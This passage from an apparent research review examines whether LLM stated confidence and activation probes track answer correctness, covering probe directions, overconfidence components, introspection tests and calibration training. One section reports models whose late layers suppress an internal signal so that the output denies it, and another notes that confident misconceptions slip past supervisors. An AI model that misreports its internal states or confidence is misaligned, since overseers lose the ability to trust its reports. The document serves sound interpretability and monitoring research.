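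Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two probes' lists of weights, and $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in a space with several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the probes' directions were hardly more alike than chance.

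This is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes with very different weights can give similar scores. Suppose two of the numbers in an activation always rise and fall together. If one probe reads only the first number and another reads only the second, they will agree on every question, even though the cosine between their weights is 0.

Miao and Ungar address this problem in an appendix. They found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, using the same activations for both. They found the directions one at a time, removing each before looking for the next, so that they would also find duplicates. They then made three comparisons.

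1. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer. For random sets of the same size it was about 79.
2. Removing all ten accuracy directions from the activations left a new probe for stated confidence with 96 to 99% of its explanatory power. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%. Removing a quantity's own ten directions left almost nothing.
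3. The best-matching combinations of the two sets had a correlation of at most 0.40, and mostly between 0.23 and 0.36.

The two signals are therefore largely separate, with some overlap. This fits the AUROC results for untrained models, whose stated confidence usually ranks answers better than chance but worse than a probe does. However, all three comparisons measure what a probe can predict. Miao and Ungar did not test directly whether the model uses the accuracy directions when it states its confidence, which would have required removing them from the running model and checking whether the stated number changed.

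Their other main finding is that the prompt affects how the confidence and accuracy directions align. Here they used a simpler method to measure the confidence direction, subtracting the average activation for low-confidence questions from the average for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but it was negative throughout and reached −0.63 at layer 15 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. So under the joint prompt, activations that went with high stated confidence tended to resemble those that went with failure.

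(The +0.26 doesn't contradict the figure of 0.04. A difference of averages picks up everything that tends to accompany high confidence, such as an easy topic, while a fitted probe gives weight only to what improves its prediction.)

Miao and Ungar call this reversal the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of competence, which inflates its confidence on hard problems. Their set-up makes this explanation doubtful. The joint prompt has the model give its rating first and its solution second, and they took activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The work of solving the problem therefore can't have changed the activations, though the instruction to solve it may have. Kale also found that confidence stated after answering was usually a little better than confidence stated before, which would be surprising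 if solving a problem generally made the rating less accurate. Miao and Ungar also plot the reversal for only one model, the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had not been trained to follow instructions.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested one possible explanation of what the separate signal for stated confidence represents. It used eight models, including GPT-4o and four reasoning models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence. In a separate step, it saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

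Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each set of stated confidences. The first measured how well the confidences ranked answers the model stood by above answers it withheld, and the second how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format, the first AUROC was higher by 0.16 on average. With token probability in place of stated confidence, the average difference in the non-reasoning models was only 0.015.

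Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions to withhold answers better than it predicts correctness, even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 60% and gives the rest. Its confidence then predicts those decisions with an AUROC of 1, but how well it predicts correctness still depends on how well the estimate separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

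Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could predict. In the four non-reasoning models, token probability was the best available guide to correctness, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. If stated confidence were a noisy version of the same estimate, only noise would be left. But the remainder still predicted which answers the model would withhold (median AUROC 0.64), though it predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had similarly found that stated confidence helps predict withheld answers even after accounting for token probability.

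This test works less well for the reasoning models, because token probability predicts correctness poorly once a model has reasoned its way to an answer. But the basic pattern was the same. Stated confidence predicted the decision better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

Kumaran also fitted two probes to the activation just after the answer in Gemma 4 31B, before any prompt about withholding answers. The probe for the model's later decision to withhold reached an AUROC of 0.94, while the probe for correctness reached 0.66. The cosine between their directions was −0.01. Projected onto the decision direction, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of the answers, and the model later withheld 15.3%. At the end of the question, before the answer, the decision probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. Most of the decision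 signal therefore forms as the model answers, about where the retrieval study found stored confidence in Gemma 3.

These results don't show that the model distinguishes its commitment to an answer from its belief that the answer is right. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will express high confidence and stand by the answer, so their confidence will predict whether they keep the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The same could be true of a model that misjudges its own answer, because it rereads that answer both when rating it and when deciding whether to withhold it. Removing token probability would not remove an error that both steps share. Kumaran allows that stated confidence can still count as confidence and carries some information about correctness. The safest reading is that the number reflects how settled the model is on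 its answer, whether or not it should be.

Activations may not always contain much more information about correctness than the model's outputs, and where they don't, the stated number misses little. On SimpleQA questions with four answer options added, the correctness probe's AUROC of 0.66 was about the same as that from combining token probability with the two kinds of stated confidence. The linear probe therefore found nothing about correctness that the outputs lacked. Xi and colleagues also found one of the probe's smallest leads on SimpleQA.

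### Components that push the number up

None of this explains why the stated numbers are so high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence in wrong answers. They used two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

Zhao and colleagues replaced each wrong answer in the transcript with the correct one. With each version, they measured how strongly the model favored high numbers such as 90 over low numbers such as 10 just before it wrote its rating. In some cases, the correct answer sharply reduced this preference. They kept those cases and traced which components caused the difference between the two runs.

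They found a small group of components, mostly in the middle and late layers. Some were attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and others were MLP blocks, which process each token's vector separately. In Qwen2.5-3B, eight of the ten most important components on one dataset were also in the top ten on the other two. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections eliminated 74 to 79% of the preference for high numbers in the cases they studied.

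They then checked whether these components respond to correctness by trying other replacements for the model's answer. One question was about Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect".

| Replacement | Example | Average change in preference for high numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
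| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated words | board game | −8.68 |

Replacing the model's own answer lowered confidence by about the same amount whether the replacement was right, wrong or absurd. In these cases the components seem to reflect confidence in what the model said, whether or not it was true, as the commitment account would predict.

But Zhao and colleagues chose these cases because the right answer had lowered the model's confidence. When they repeated the search on cases in which the right answer had raised it, the top ten components were entirely different. The models therefore have other components that can raise confidence when the right answer appears, so the result doesn't show that stated confidence as a whole is insensitive to correctness.

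The components that inflate the stated number mostly differ from those that retrieve the answer, which is consistent with the work on directions. Only about three of the top ten were the same, and the retrieval components also appeared in earlier layers. A follow-up with Qwen2.5-7B again found the inflating components in the middle and late layers.

Weakening these components lowered the stated confidence and greatly improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of questions about well-known and obscure entities, the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.570 to 0.018. A standard method that rescales confidence using answers marked right or wrong did slightly better, at 0.008. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, so their results don't show whether the weakened model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The inflating components can explain why stated numbers are too high, but they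 explain the probe's better ranking only if they also make the stated numbers worse at ranking answers, for example by pushing most of those numbers to the same few high values.

### A denial in the last layers

Another possibility is that the model registers something in its middle layers and then suppresses it before writing. The best example comes from a different task, in which *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could detect deliberate changes to its activations.

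1. They added a vector for a concept, such as "cats" or "death", to the model's middle layers while it processed an earlier exchange.
2. They removed the vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.
3. They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

With a plain prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one, so anyone reading the model's answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. But the researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, turning activations into word probabilities, to the activations of earlier layers. After an injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, and then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

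The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9% when the prompt included an explanation of how a language model could have access to its earlier internal states, along with the abstract of a paper reporting such an ability. With the same prompt but no injection, it rose only to 0.8%. The model could also pick out many of the injected concepts from a list, though never "cats" or "bread". A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

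The finding is hard to generalize because it depends on the prompt. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same explanatory text reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In the Qwen model, injections also shifted the answers to some unrelated questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Part of the effect might therefore come from injections generally disturbing answers where the model is unsure.

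Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training might have taught Qwen to deny unusual abilities, that claims to have such abilities might be rare in its training text, or that an unfamiliar question might trigger a default "no". They tested none of these explanations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, where some internal features produce "No" by default and others switch them off when there is evidence of an injection. Nobody has shown that the same features are responsible in Qwen.

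This evidence shows that a model's middle layers can register a fact about its own processing even when its output states the opposite. It doesn't concern whether an answer is correct, so it doesn't show that models suppress doubts about their answers in the same way. The inflating components in Qwen2.5-3B are the closest evidence of such suppression, since most of them are in layers 24 to 35 of 36 and raise the stated number. But the replacement test suggests that they add unearned confidence rather than block an accurate estimate from reaching the output.

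### Is it a failure to read out?

Several of these findings fit together. Cached retrieval describes when confidence forms and how it reaches the output, and the commitment account describes what that confidence represents. The components found by Zhao and colleagues could help turn it into a high stated number. One study also found that the direction for correctness was nearly perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence, and another study, of a different model, found that it was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the later decision.

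The commitment account conflicts with Miao and Ungar's claim of a readout failure. Their claim assumes that the stated number is meant to report the accuracy signal and that something goes wrong on the way. If the number instead reports how settled the model is, it may be a fairly good readout of a different quantity. In that case, repairing the path between the two signals would not be enough, because the model would first have to base its number on accuracy.

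A related study, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), found a clear readout failure, in which the answer format kept models from reporting information they had. It tested whether models can tell which of two things causes the other. Some models gave confident wrong answers in a yes-or-no format, even though a probe could read the correct causal direction from their activations with at least 94% accuracy. The same models were almost always right when choosing between options A and B. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing one late-layer activation corrected more than half of 42 wrong yes-or-no answers, while adding an average direction corrected only 8.

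So far, stated confidence has no equivalent of the A-or-B format. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities did not by itself make its stated confidence follow them, and that a change of tone could raise the number without making it more informative. Miao and Ungar used steering to make stated numbers match accuracy much better, but a separate probe had to estimate the accuracy and set the steering strength for each question. Their result therefore doesn't show that the model can use the accuracy signal to set the number without outside help.

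The experiments therefore don't fully support the term "readout failure" for models that haven't been trained to report their confidence. Suppose a model was trained on answers marked right or wrong, and learned to state confidence numbers that rank its answers as well as a probe does. If removing the accuracy directions then made those numbers worse, this would show that the accuracy signal can reach the output and that the model wasn't using it before training.

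## Does a probe read the model's knowledge of itself?

A probe mostly doesn't seem to read the model's knowledge of itself. It predicts errors mainly by recognizing the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong, and a different model's activations usually work about as well for this. On factual questions, probes also pick up a weak signal specific to the model. They are poor at picking out the right answer from several answers to the same question, and they give fairly high scores to mistakes the model makes consistently. Stated confidence has not passed the equivalent tests either.

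Suppose a quiz mixes questions about capital cities with questions about minor medieval bishops. Anyone who has seen a model's past results can predict that it will miss more of the bishop questions. A probe can learn to make the same prediction, because activations reflect the topic of the question. The probe could then have a high AUROC without reflecting anything about how the model arrived at a particular answer. This is a practical concern, because the classifier that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built without activations usually beat their probe on TriviaQA.

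### Another model's activations work almost as well

A model has privileged access to a fact about itself if its internals give information about that fact that an outside observer of the same inputs lacks. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by using a second language model as the outside observer. The researchers trained two probes to predict whether the first model had answered questions correctly, one using that model's activations and the other using the second model's activations on the same questions. If the first model's activations hold information about its knowledge that the questions don't reveal, the probe trained on them should predict its errors better.

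They ran this test on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and later added the larger Qwen3 32B. All the probes read the end of the question. The table shows the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers.

| Dataset | Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | all | +0.017 | +0.002 | −0.005 |
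| Mintaka | models disagree | +0.023 | +0.032 | +0.016 |
| TriviaQA | all | +0.018 | 0.000 | −0.010 |
| TriviaQA | models disagree | +0.034 | +0.018 | +0.015 |
| HotpotQA | all | +0.021 | −0.012 | −0.007 |
| HotpotQA | models disagree | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.015 |

On the full datasets, only Gemma's own probe had a clear advantage. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' errors, so Gemma may simply represent questions better. In mathematics, no model's own probe had an advantage.

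Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these results were misleading because the models often succeeded and failed on the same questions. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A probe on one model's activations might therefore predict another model's errors by detecting how likely its own model was to be right. To remove this effect, they scored the same probes, without refitting them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own probe did better than the other model's probe in all nine factual comparisons in the table, and seven of the differences were statistically significant.

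In mathematics, a model's own probe still had no advantage. On the competition problems in the MATH dataset, every model's own probe did slightly worse than the best probe on another model. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what each model happened to memorize, whereas any model can detect the difficulty of a mathematics problem from its text. The results by layer fit this explanation. On factual questions, the advantage was near zero in the early layers and became reliable between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the model, where models seem to retrieve facts.

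The model-specific signal is weak, however. The paper also gives each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so the AUROCs themselves can be worked out. On the factual questions where models disagreed, a model's own probe reached only about 0.50 to 0.57, and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer. Two features of the test make the true size hard to judge:

- The probes learned from all the questions, where shared difficulty is the more useful cue, so they may have missed some of the model-specific signal.
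- When two models disagree, the other model's success always means the first model's failure. Anything in the other model's activations that reflects its own success therefore counts against its probe, which widens the gap.

On factual questions, the probes seem to rely mostly on how familiar the model is with the people and things mentioned. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, put them in a sentence of the form "This text discusses...", and fitted probes on the activations for that sentence. These probes kept 54% of the original probes' lead over chance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. They kept 76% on MATH, where words such as "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K, a set of school word problems, they fell to chance, because it is hard to judge a problem's difficulty from the fact that it mentions a savings account.

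The test covers only activations from before the model starts to answer. Activations might hold more privileged information after the model has reasoned and answered, but a fair comparison would then have to show the other model the same reasoning and answer.

The null result on the full datasets could also be useful. Outsiders can't probe a closed model, but they can mark its answers and fit a probe on an open model that reads the same questions. How well this would work for the strongest closed models is unknown, since all the models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters.

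### Recognizing the question or judging the answer

A model that answers the same question ten times may be right on some attempts and wrong on others. If a probe detects whether a particular answer is right, it should score the right answers higher than the wrong ones. Within-question AUROC isolates this ability because it compares only answers to the same question, while ordinary AUROC also compares answers to different questions.

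For a question with a set $R$ of right answers and a set $W$ of wrong ones, within-question AUROC is

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{q} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in W}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i>s_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i=s_j]\Bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The result is then combined over all questions that have both right and wrong answers.

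Ordinary AUROC and within-question AUROC can differ greatly. Suppose a model attempts two questions ten times each, and answers the easy one correctly nine times and the hard one once. A probe gives every answer to the easy question a score of 0.9 and every answer to the hard one 0.1. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 100 pairs. The probe scores the right answer higher in 81 pairs and lower in one, and the other 18 are ties between answers to the same question. Its ordinary AUROC is therefore 0.90, but its within-question AUROC is 0.5, because it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

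The probe of Xi and colleagues is only slightly better than that. On about a quarter of their questions, the model gave both right and wrong answers in ten attempts. The table compares the probe on those questions with stated confidence and answer frequency (how often the model gave the same answer).

| Model and dataset | Probe, ordinary AUROC | Probe, within question | Answer frequency, within question | Stated confidence, within question |
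|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-14B, all four | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B, all four | – | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

The probe is therefore a poor tool for answer selection, which means sampling several answers and keeping the best. Xi and colleagues kept the answer with the highest probe score and compared this with majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. The two methods were about equally accurate, and both were far less accurate than always picking a correct answer when the samples included one. This was true at every layer and with up to 32 samples per question.

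The probe's position explains only part of this. The probe reads the activation just before the answer, after reasoning that often already contains the answer, so the activation could hold information about that particular answer. How the probe was fitted may matter more. A probe trained on thousands of different questions can reduce its penalty mostly by telling the questions apart, and small differences between answers to the same question have little influence on its weights.

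In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) removed that incentive. They studied code written by diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. They used only programming problems with both passing and failing attempts. In their main comparisons, they also subtracted each problem's average activation before fitting the probe, so the probe could not use the problem's difficulty. With DiffuCoder-7B, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.842.

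This signal reflects the code's general style and, to some extent, what the code does. When Miglani and colleagues made small changes such as replacing "<" with "<=", the probe still distinguished passing programs from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69.

But the model's output probabilities were about as informative. For DiffuCoder-7B, a score based on the spread of these probabilities reached 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, an ordinary left-to-right model, the probe reached 0.677 and token probability 0.703. The DiffuCoder comparison covers only 19 problems, and Miglani and colleagues chose the best layer on the same data they used for scoring, which favors the probe. So probes can rank answers to the same problem, but these results give little evidence that they use information missing from the output probabilities.

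### The dispute over hidden knowledge

Gekhman and colleagues argue in *Inside-Out* (2025) that models hold more factual knowledge internally than they express in their answers. If so, a probe should often be able to identify a correct answer that the model usually doesn't give.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, found little sign of this. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with true and false sentences and got nearly the same results, then made the test harder in two ways.

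First, they replaced the random falsehoods with ones that were plausible to the model. A sentence that gives hydrogen the atomic number 34 is easy to reject, and a probe might detect only that it is odd. With plausible falsehoods, the probe's accuracy with Llama 2 7B fell from 83% to between 74% and 77%, depending on the training data. It still classified most sentences correctly, so it had been detecting more than oddness.

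Second, they had the model answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only the questions it got right about half the time. Recognizing the question doesn't help a probe on this set, because each question has about as many right answers as wrong ones. Averaged over question sources, the probes were 56% to 59% accurate, depending on the model and layer, compared with 50% for guessing. Results on two other question sets were similar.

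Servedio and colleagues used older models and tested each probe on a quiz website that was not in the probe's training data, so better probes may exist. Xi and colleagues found a within-question AUROC of 0.743 for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, which is clearly above chance.

Whether such a signal counts as hidden knowledge depends on what it is compared with. For both of Xi and colleagues' models, the probe ranked answers to the same question better than stated confidence did, so the activations contain information that stated confidence doesn't. But much of that information also shows up in the model's answers, because it gives right answers more often than wrong ones. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well as the probe. A model may still encode facts that it rarely or never gives as answers, but these results suggest that a linear probe can't reliably find them among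 the model's own samples.

### Errors that look like knowledge

A confident misconception is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. These errors are the hardest for any self-assessment to catch, because asking the model again or counting its answers doesn't reveal them.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that activations mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something, and that what it recalls can be wrong. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with an arbitrary city, such as "Portland". The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates him with that city. The activations behind the second error could look much like those behind correct recall.

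To separate the two kinds of error, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B more than 12,000 factual sentences to complete. They then blocked later tokens from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called an error associated if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and unassociated otherwise. For each kind, they fitted probes to tell the errors from correct answers. The table shows the probes' AUROC.

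| Method | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

The definition makes some of this similarity inevitable, because it selects errors that depend on the subject's name as heavily as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also found that changing the activations of the subject or the last token affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, which the definition doesn't guarantee. A probe might do better than 0.69, because they took the last-token activation from the final layer and other studies got better results from middle layers.

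Associated errors were only 16% of Llama's errors overall, but they made up nearly 30% of its errors on the most popular subjects (measured by Wikipedia page views), which people are likely to ask about. It was also harder to train Llama to decline questions that produce these errors. After Cheang and colleagues trained it to decline questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. After the same training on associated errors, it declined only 33%.

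Xi and colleagues found similar behavior on multiple-choice questions, which they asked with the options in four different orders. The table groups the questions by whether Qwen3-14B's usual answer stayed the same.

| Qwen3-14B's usual answer | Share of answers right | Average stated confidence | Average probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Changes with the order | 42.0% | 0.85 | 0.57 |
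| The same wrong option in every order | 4.4% | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The probe gives confident misconceptions lower scores on average than stable right answers, and the gap is wider than the gap in stated confidence. But it scores them higher than the questions on which the model wavers, even though the model is right about ten times as often on the wavering questions. A supervisor who checked the lowest scores first would therefore tend to check the wavering answers before the misconceptions. The score seems to reflect both how settled the model's answer is and how likely it is to be right, much like stated confidence in Kumaran's commitment account.

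### Confident errors in financial documents

Wang's *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters read excerpts from company filings and calculated figures such as growth rates. Wang called an answer confident if eight further samples all gave the same number. On the FinQA dataset, 15 to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

The probe used the average activation over the response tokens. Wang compared it with token probability and P(True), but not with confidence stated in words. Another probe used activations from only the question and document, before the model began its response. The table shows AUROC among confident answers.

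| Dataset and model | Best of token probability and P(True) | Probe before the response | Probe on the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The probe's lead is well established on FinQA, but on TAT-QA, where each model made only 44 to 74 confident errors, it could be due to chance for two of the three models. The FinQA result has practical value. When Wang flagged the 5% of Qwen3-8B's confident answers that the probe scored worst, 79% of them were wrong, although this caught only 17% of the confident errors.

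These numbers conflict less with Cheang and colleagues' findings than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Cheang and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, which is within Wang's range of 0.68 to 0.77. It beat token probability by 0.20, while Wang's probe beat the best alternative on FinQA by 0.13 to 0.15. The probes are unreliable but better than the alternatives, and each paper emphasizes one of these findings.

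The remaining difference may come from the kind of error. A model that believes Obama was born in Chicago has a false association stored in its weights. In FinQA, the document contains the needed figures, and in the largest group of confident errors the model uses the right figures but does the wrong calculation. A model can make the same calculation error nine times without having a similar false association stored. The probe's lead was greatest for these calculation errors and for answers with the wrong sign, and smaller when the model had used the wrong figures.

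Much of the probe's success also seems to come from recognizing risky questions. On FinQA, the probe that read only the question and document scored at most 0.04 below the one that read the response. Within-question AUROC can't test this explanation for confident answers, because they are by definition the same in every sample. The probe might have learned, for instance, that the model tends to go wrong on questions about a change from a negative number, which would help predict errors without involving any self-knowledge.

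Two further results support this reading. A probe fitted on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC and usually did worse than the model's output probabilities. A general signal of error should have transferred better. Wang also found that a probe fitted on the activations of a randomly initialized model, which had learned nothing, still reached an AUROC of 0.625 on a sample of all answers. Surface features of the text could therefore explain a large part of how far the trained model's probe scores above chance (0.5).

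### The same standard for reports

Stated confidence can also be accurate without self-knowledge. A model might state low confidence in its answers about medieval bishops because its training text describes them as obscure, and it might predict for the same reason that another model would give wrong answers about them.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for a report to count as introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't reproduce. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations, such as "my answer was produced by guessing". Dependence on activations isn't enough, because everything a language model does depends on them. For example, a model that labels a review as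 negative relies on its internal representation of the review, but it isn't introspecting.

Singh and colleagues applied the first condition to experiments in which a model learns from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input, before the model had processed it, predicted these labels as well as the model did. Singh and colleagues also built labels from an arbitrary direction in the activations, unrelated to the meaning of the text. The model's accuracy then fell to about what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

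They also examined concept injection, the method that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used with Qwen. According to Singh and colleagues, Lindsey (2025) used it on Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes reported the intervention correctly. An injected vector isn't in the input, so this design meets the first condition. But an injection puts the model in an unusual state, and a model could answer "yes" whenever its state is unusual, without representing anything about its activations.

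Singh and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by including trials with a strange prompt and nothing added to the activations. For example, the prompt stated that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false alarms on normal trials, but both often reported an injection when only the prompt was strange. They still failed to distinguish strange prompts from injections when "the text was manipulated" was one of the options.

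This doesn't show that models can't introspect. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two interventions. But passing the test wouldn't show that a model introspects, because it could pass without monitoring itself, simply by reporting an intervention whenever its activations become unusually large. Singh and colleagues therefore want evidence from inside the model as well as accurate reports.

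By this standard, Kumaran and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 27B are suggestive but incomplete. They show that the model's stated confidence depends on an activation stored just after the answer. They don't show that this activation carries information an outside observer would lack, or that it represents the model's own processing rather than something else, such as how well the answer fits the question.

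More direct tests of privileged access have had mixed results:

- Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, require a model's self-report to be more reliable than any method that a third party could use at the same or lower cost. They asked models to judge their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models judged their own temperature no better than that of other models.
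- In a test of grammar, models' judgments of sentences matched their own output probabilities no better than they matched those of other models, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).
- The same overview describes a positive result from Binder and colleagues. A model trained to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations did so better than a second model trained on the same behavior.

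*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that the positive result required special training, and that the two models may simply have differed in how well they learn. Singh and colleagues add that a model could predict its own behavior by repeating the same computation, which would give it privileged access but not second-order computation.

None of these three tests concerned whether an answer was right. To test that, researchers could adapt the method of Ashuach and colleagues by having one model answer questions, asking both that model and a second one to rate the answers, and comparing the ratings on questions that only one of the two models usually gets right. If the first model's ratings were no better than the second's, its stated confidence would reflect what any capable reader could judge from the text.

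## Does the probe keep its lead when the report is trained on correctness?

A small probe on unchanged activations mostly loses its lead once the model has been trained on answers marked right or wrong to state its confidence. In the two main comparisons, the trained reports usually ranked answers better than such probes, especially on new kinds of question. A second language model, fully fine-tuned to judge the first one's answers, usually beats the trained reports, though whether that counts as a win for activations is debatable. With all of these methods, training seems to teach models to notice uncertain answers more readily than confident mistakes.

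### How to train a report

Training a model to report its confidence is difficult because each answer is marked only 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect), never 70%. Lin and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3's average score on each type of question as the label, which treats all questions of that type as equally hard. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains on the individual marks instead.

Their method uses the probabilities that the model gives to the possible confidence numbers just before it writes one. Let $q_i$ be the probability of writing the number $i$, from 0 to 100, and let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is

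$$L = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(\frac{i}{100} - z\right)^2$$

This penalty is the average Brier score the model would get if it sampled its number from its own probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong and the model is split evenly between "90" and "20". The squared errors are 0.81 and 0.04, so the penalty is 0.425. Training lowers it by moving probability from "90" to "20".

When many answers each have the same chance $p$ of being right, the average penalty is $p(1-p) + \sum_i q_i(i/100 - p)^2$. The model's confidence doesn't affect the first term, and the second is smallest when all the probability goes to the number nearest $p$. If two in three of these answers are right, the best number to write is 67. The model learns this without being given 67 as a target, because training averages the marks over answers that the model treats alike.

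Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For Llama 3.1 8B, average ECE over HotpotQA and four other datasets fell from 0.277 to 0.108. The drop was smaller for Qwen2.5-7B (0.378 to 0.287), which remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA. After learning to give percentages, the models also ranked their answers better with "high", "medium" and "low" than models trained by two earlier methods did. But the main comparisons were with prompting and other trained reports, so they don't show how a probe would have done.

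### Why honesty pays under the Brier reward

Reinforcement learning trains on whole responses. The model writes its reasoning, answer and confidence, a program computes a reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Ordinary reasoning models get a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence they state. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward to

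$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

A right answer earns $1 - (1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is

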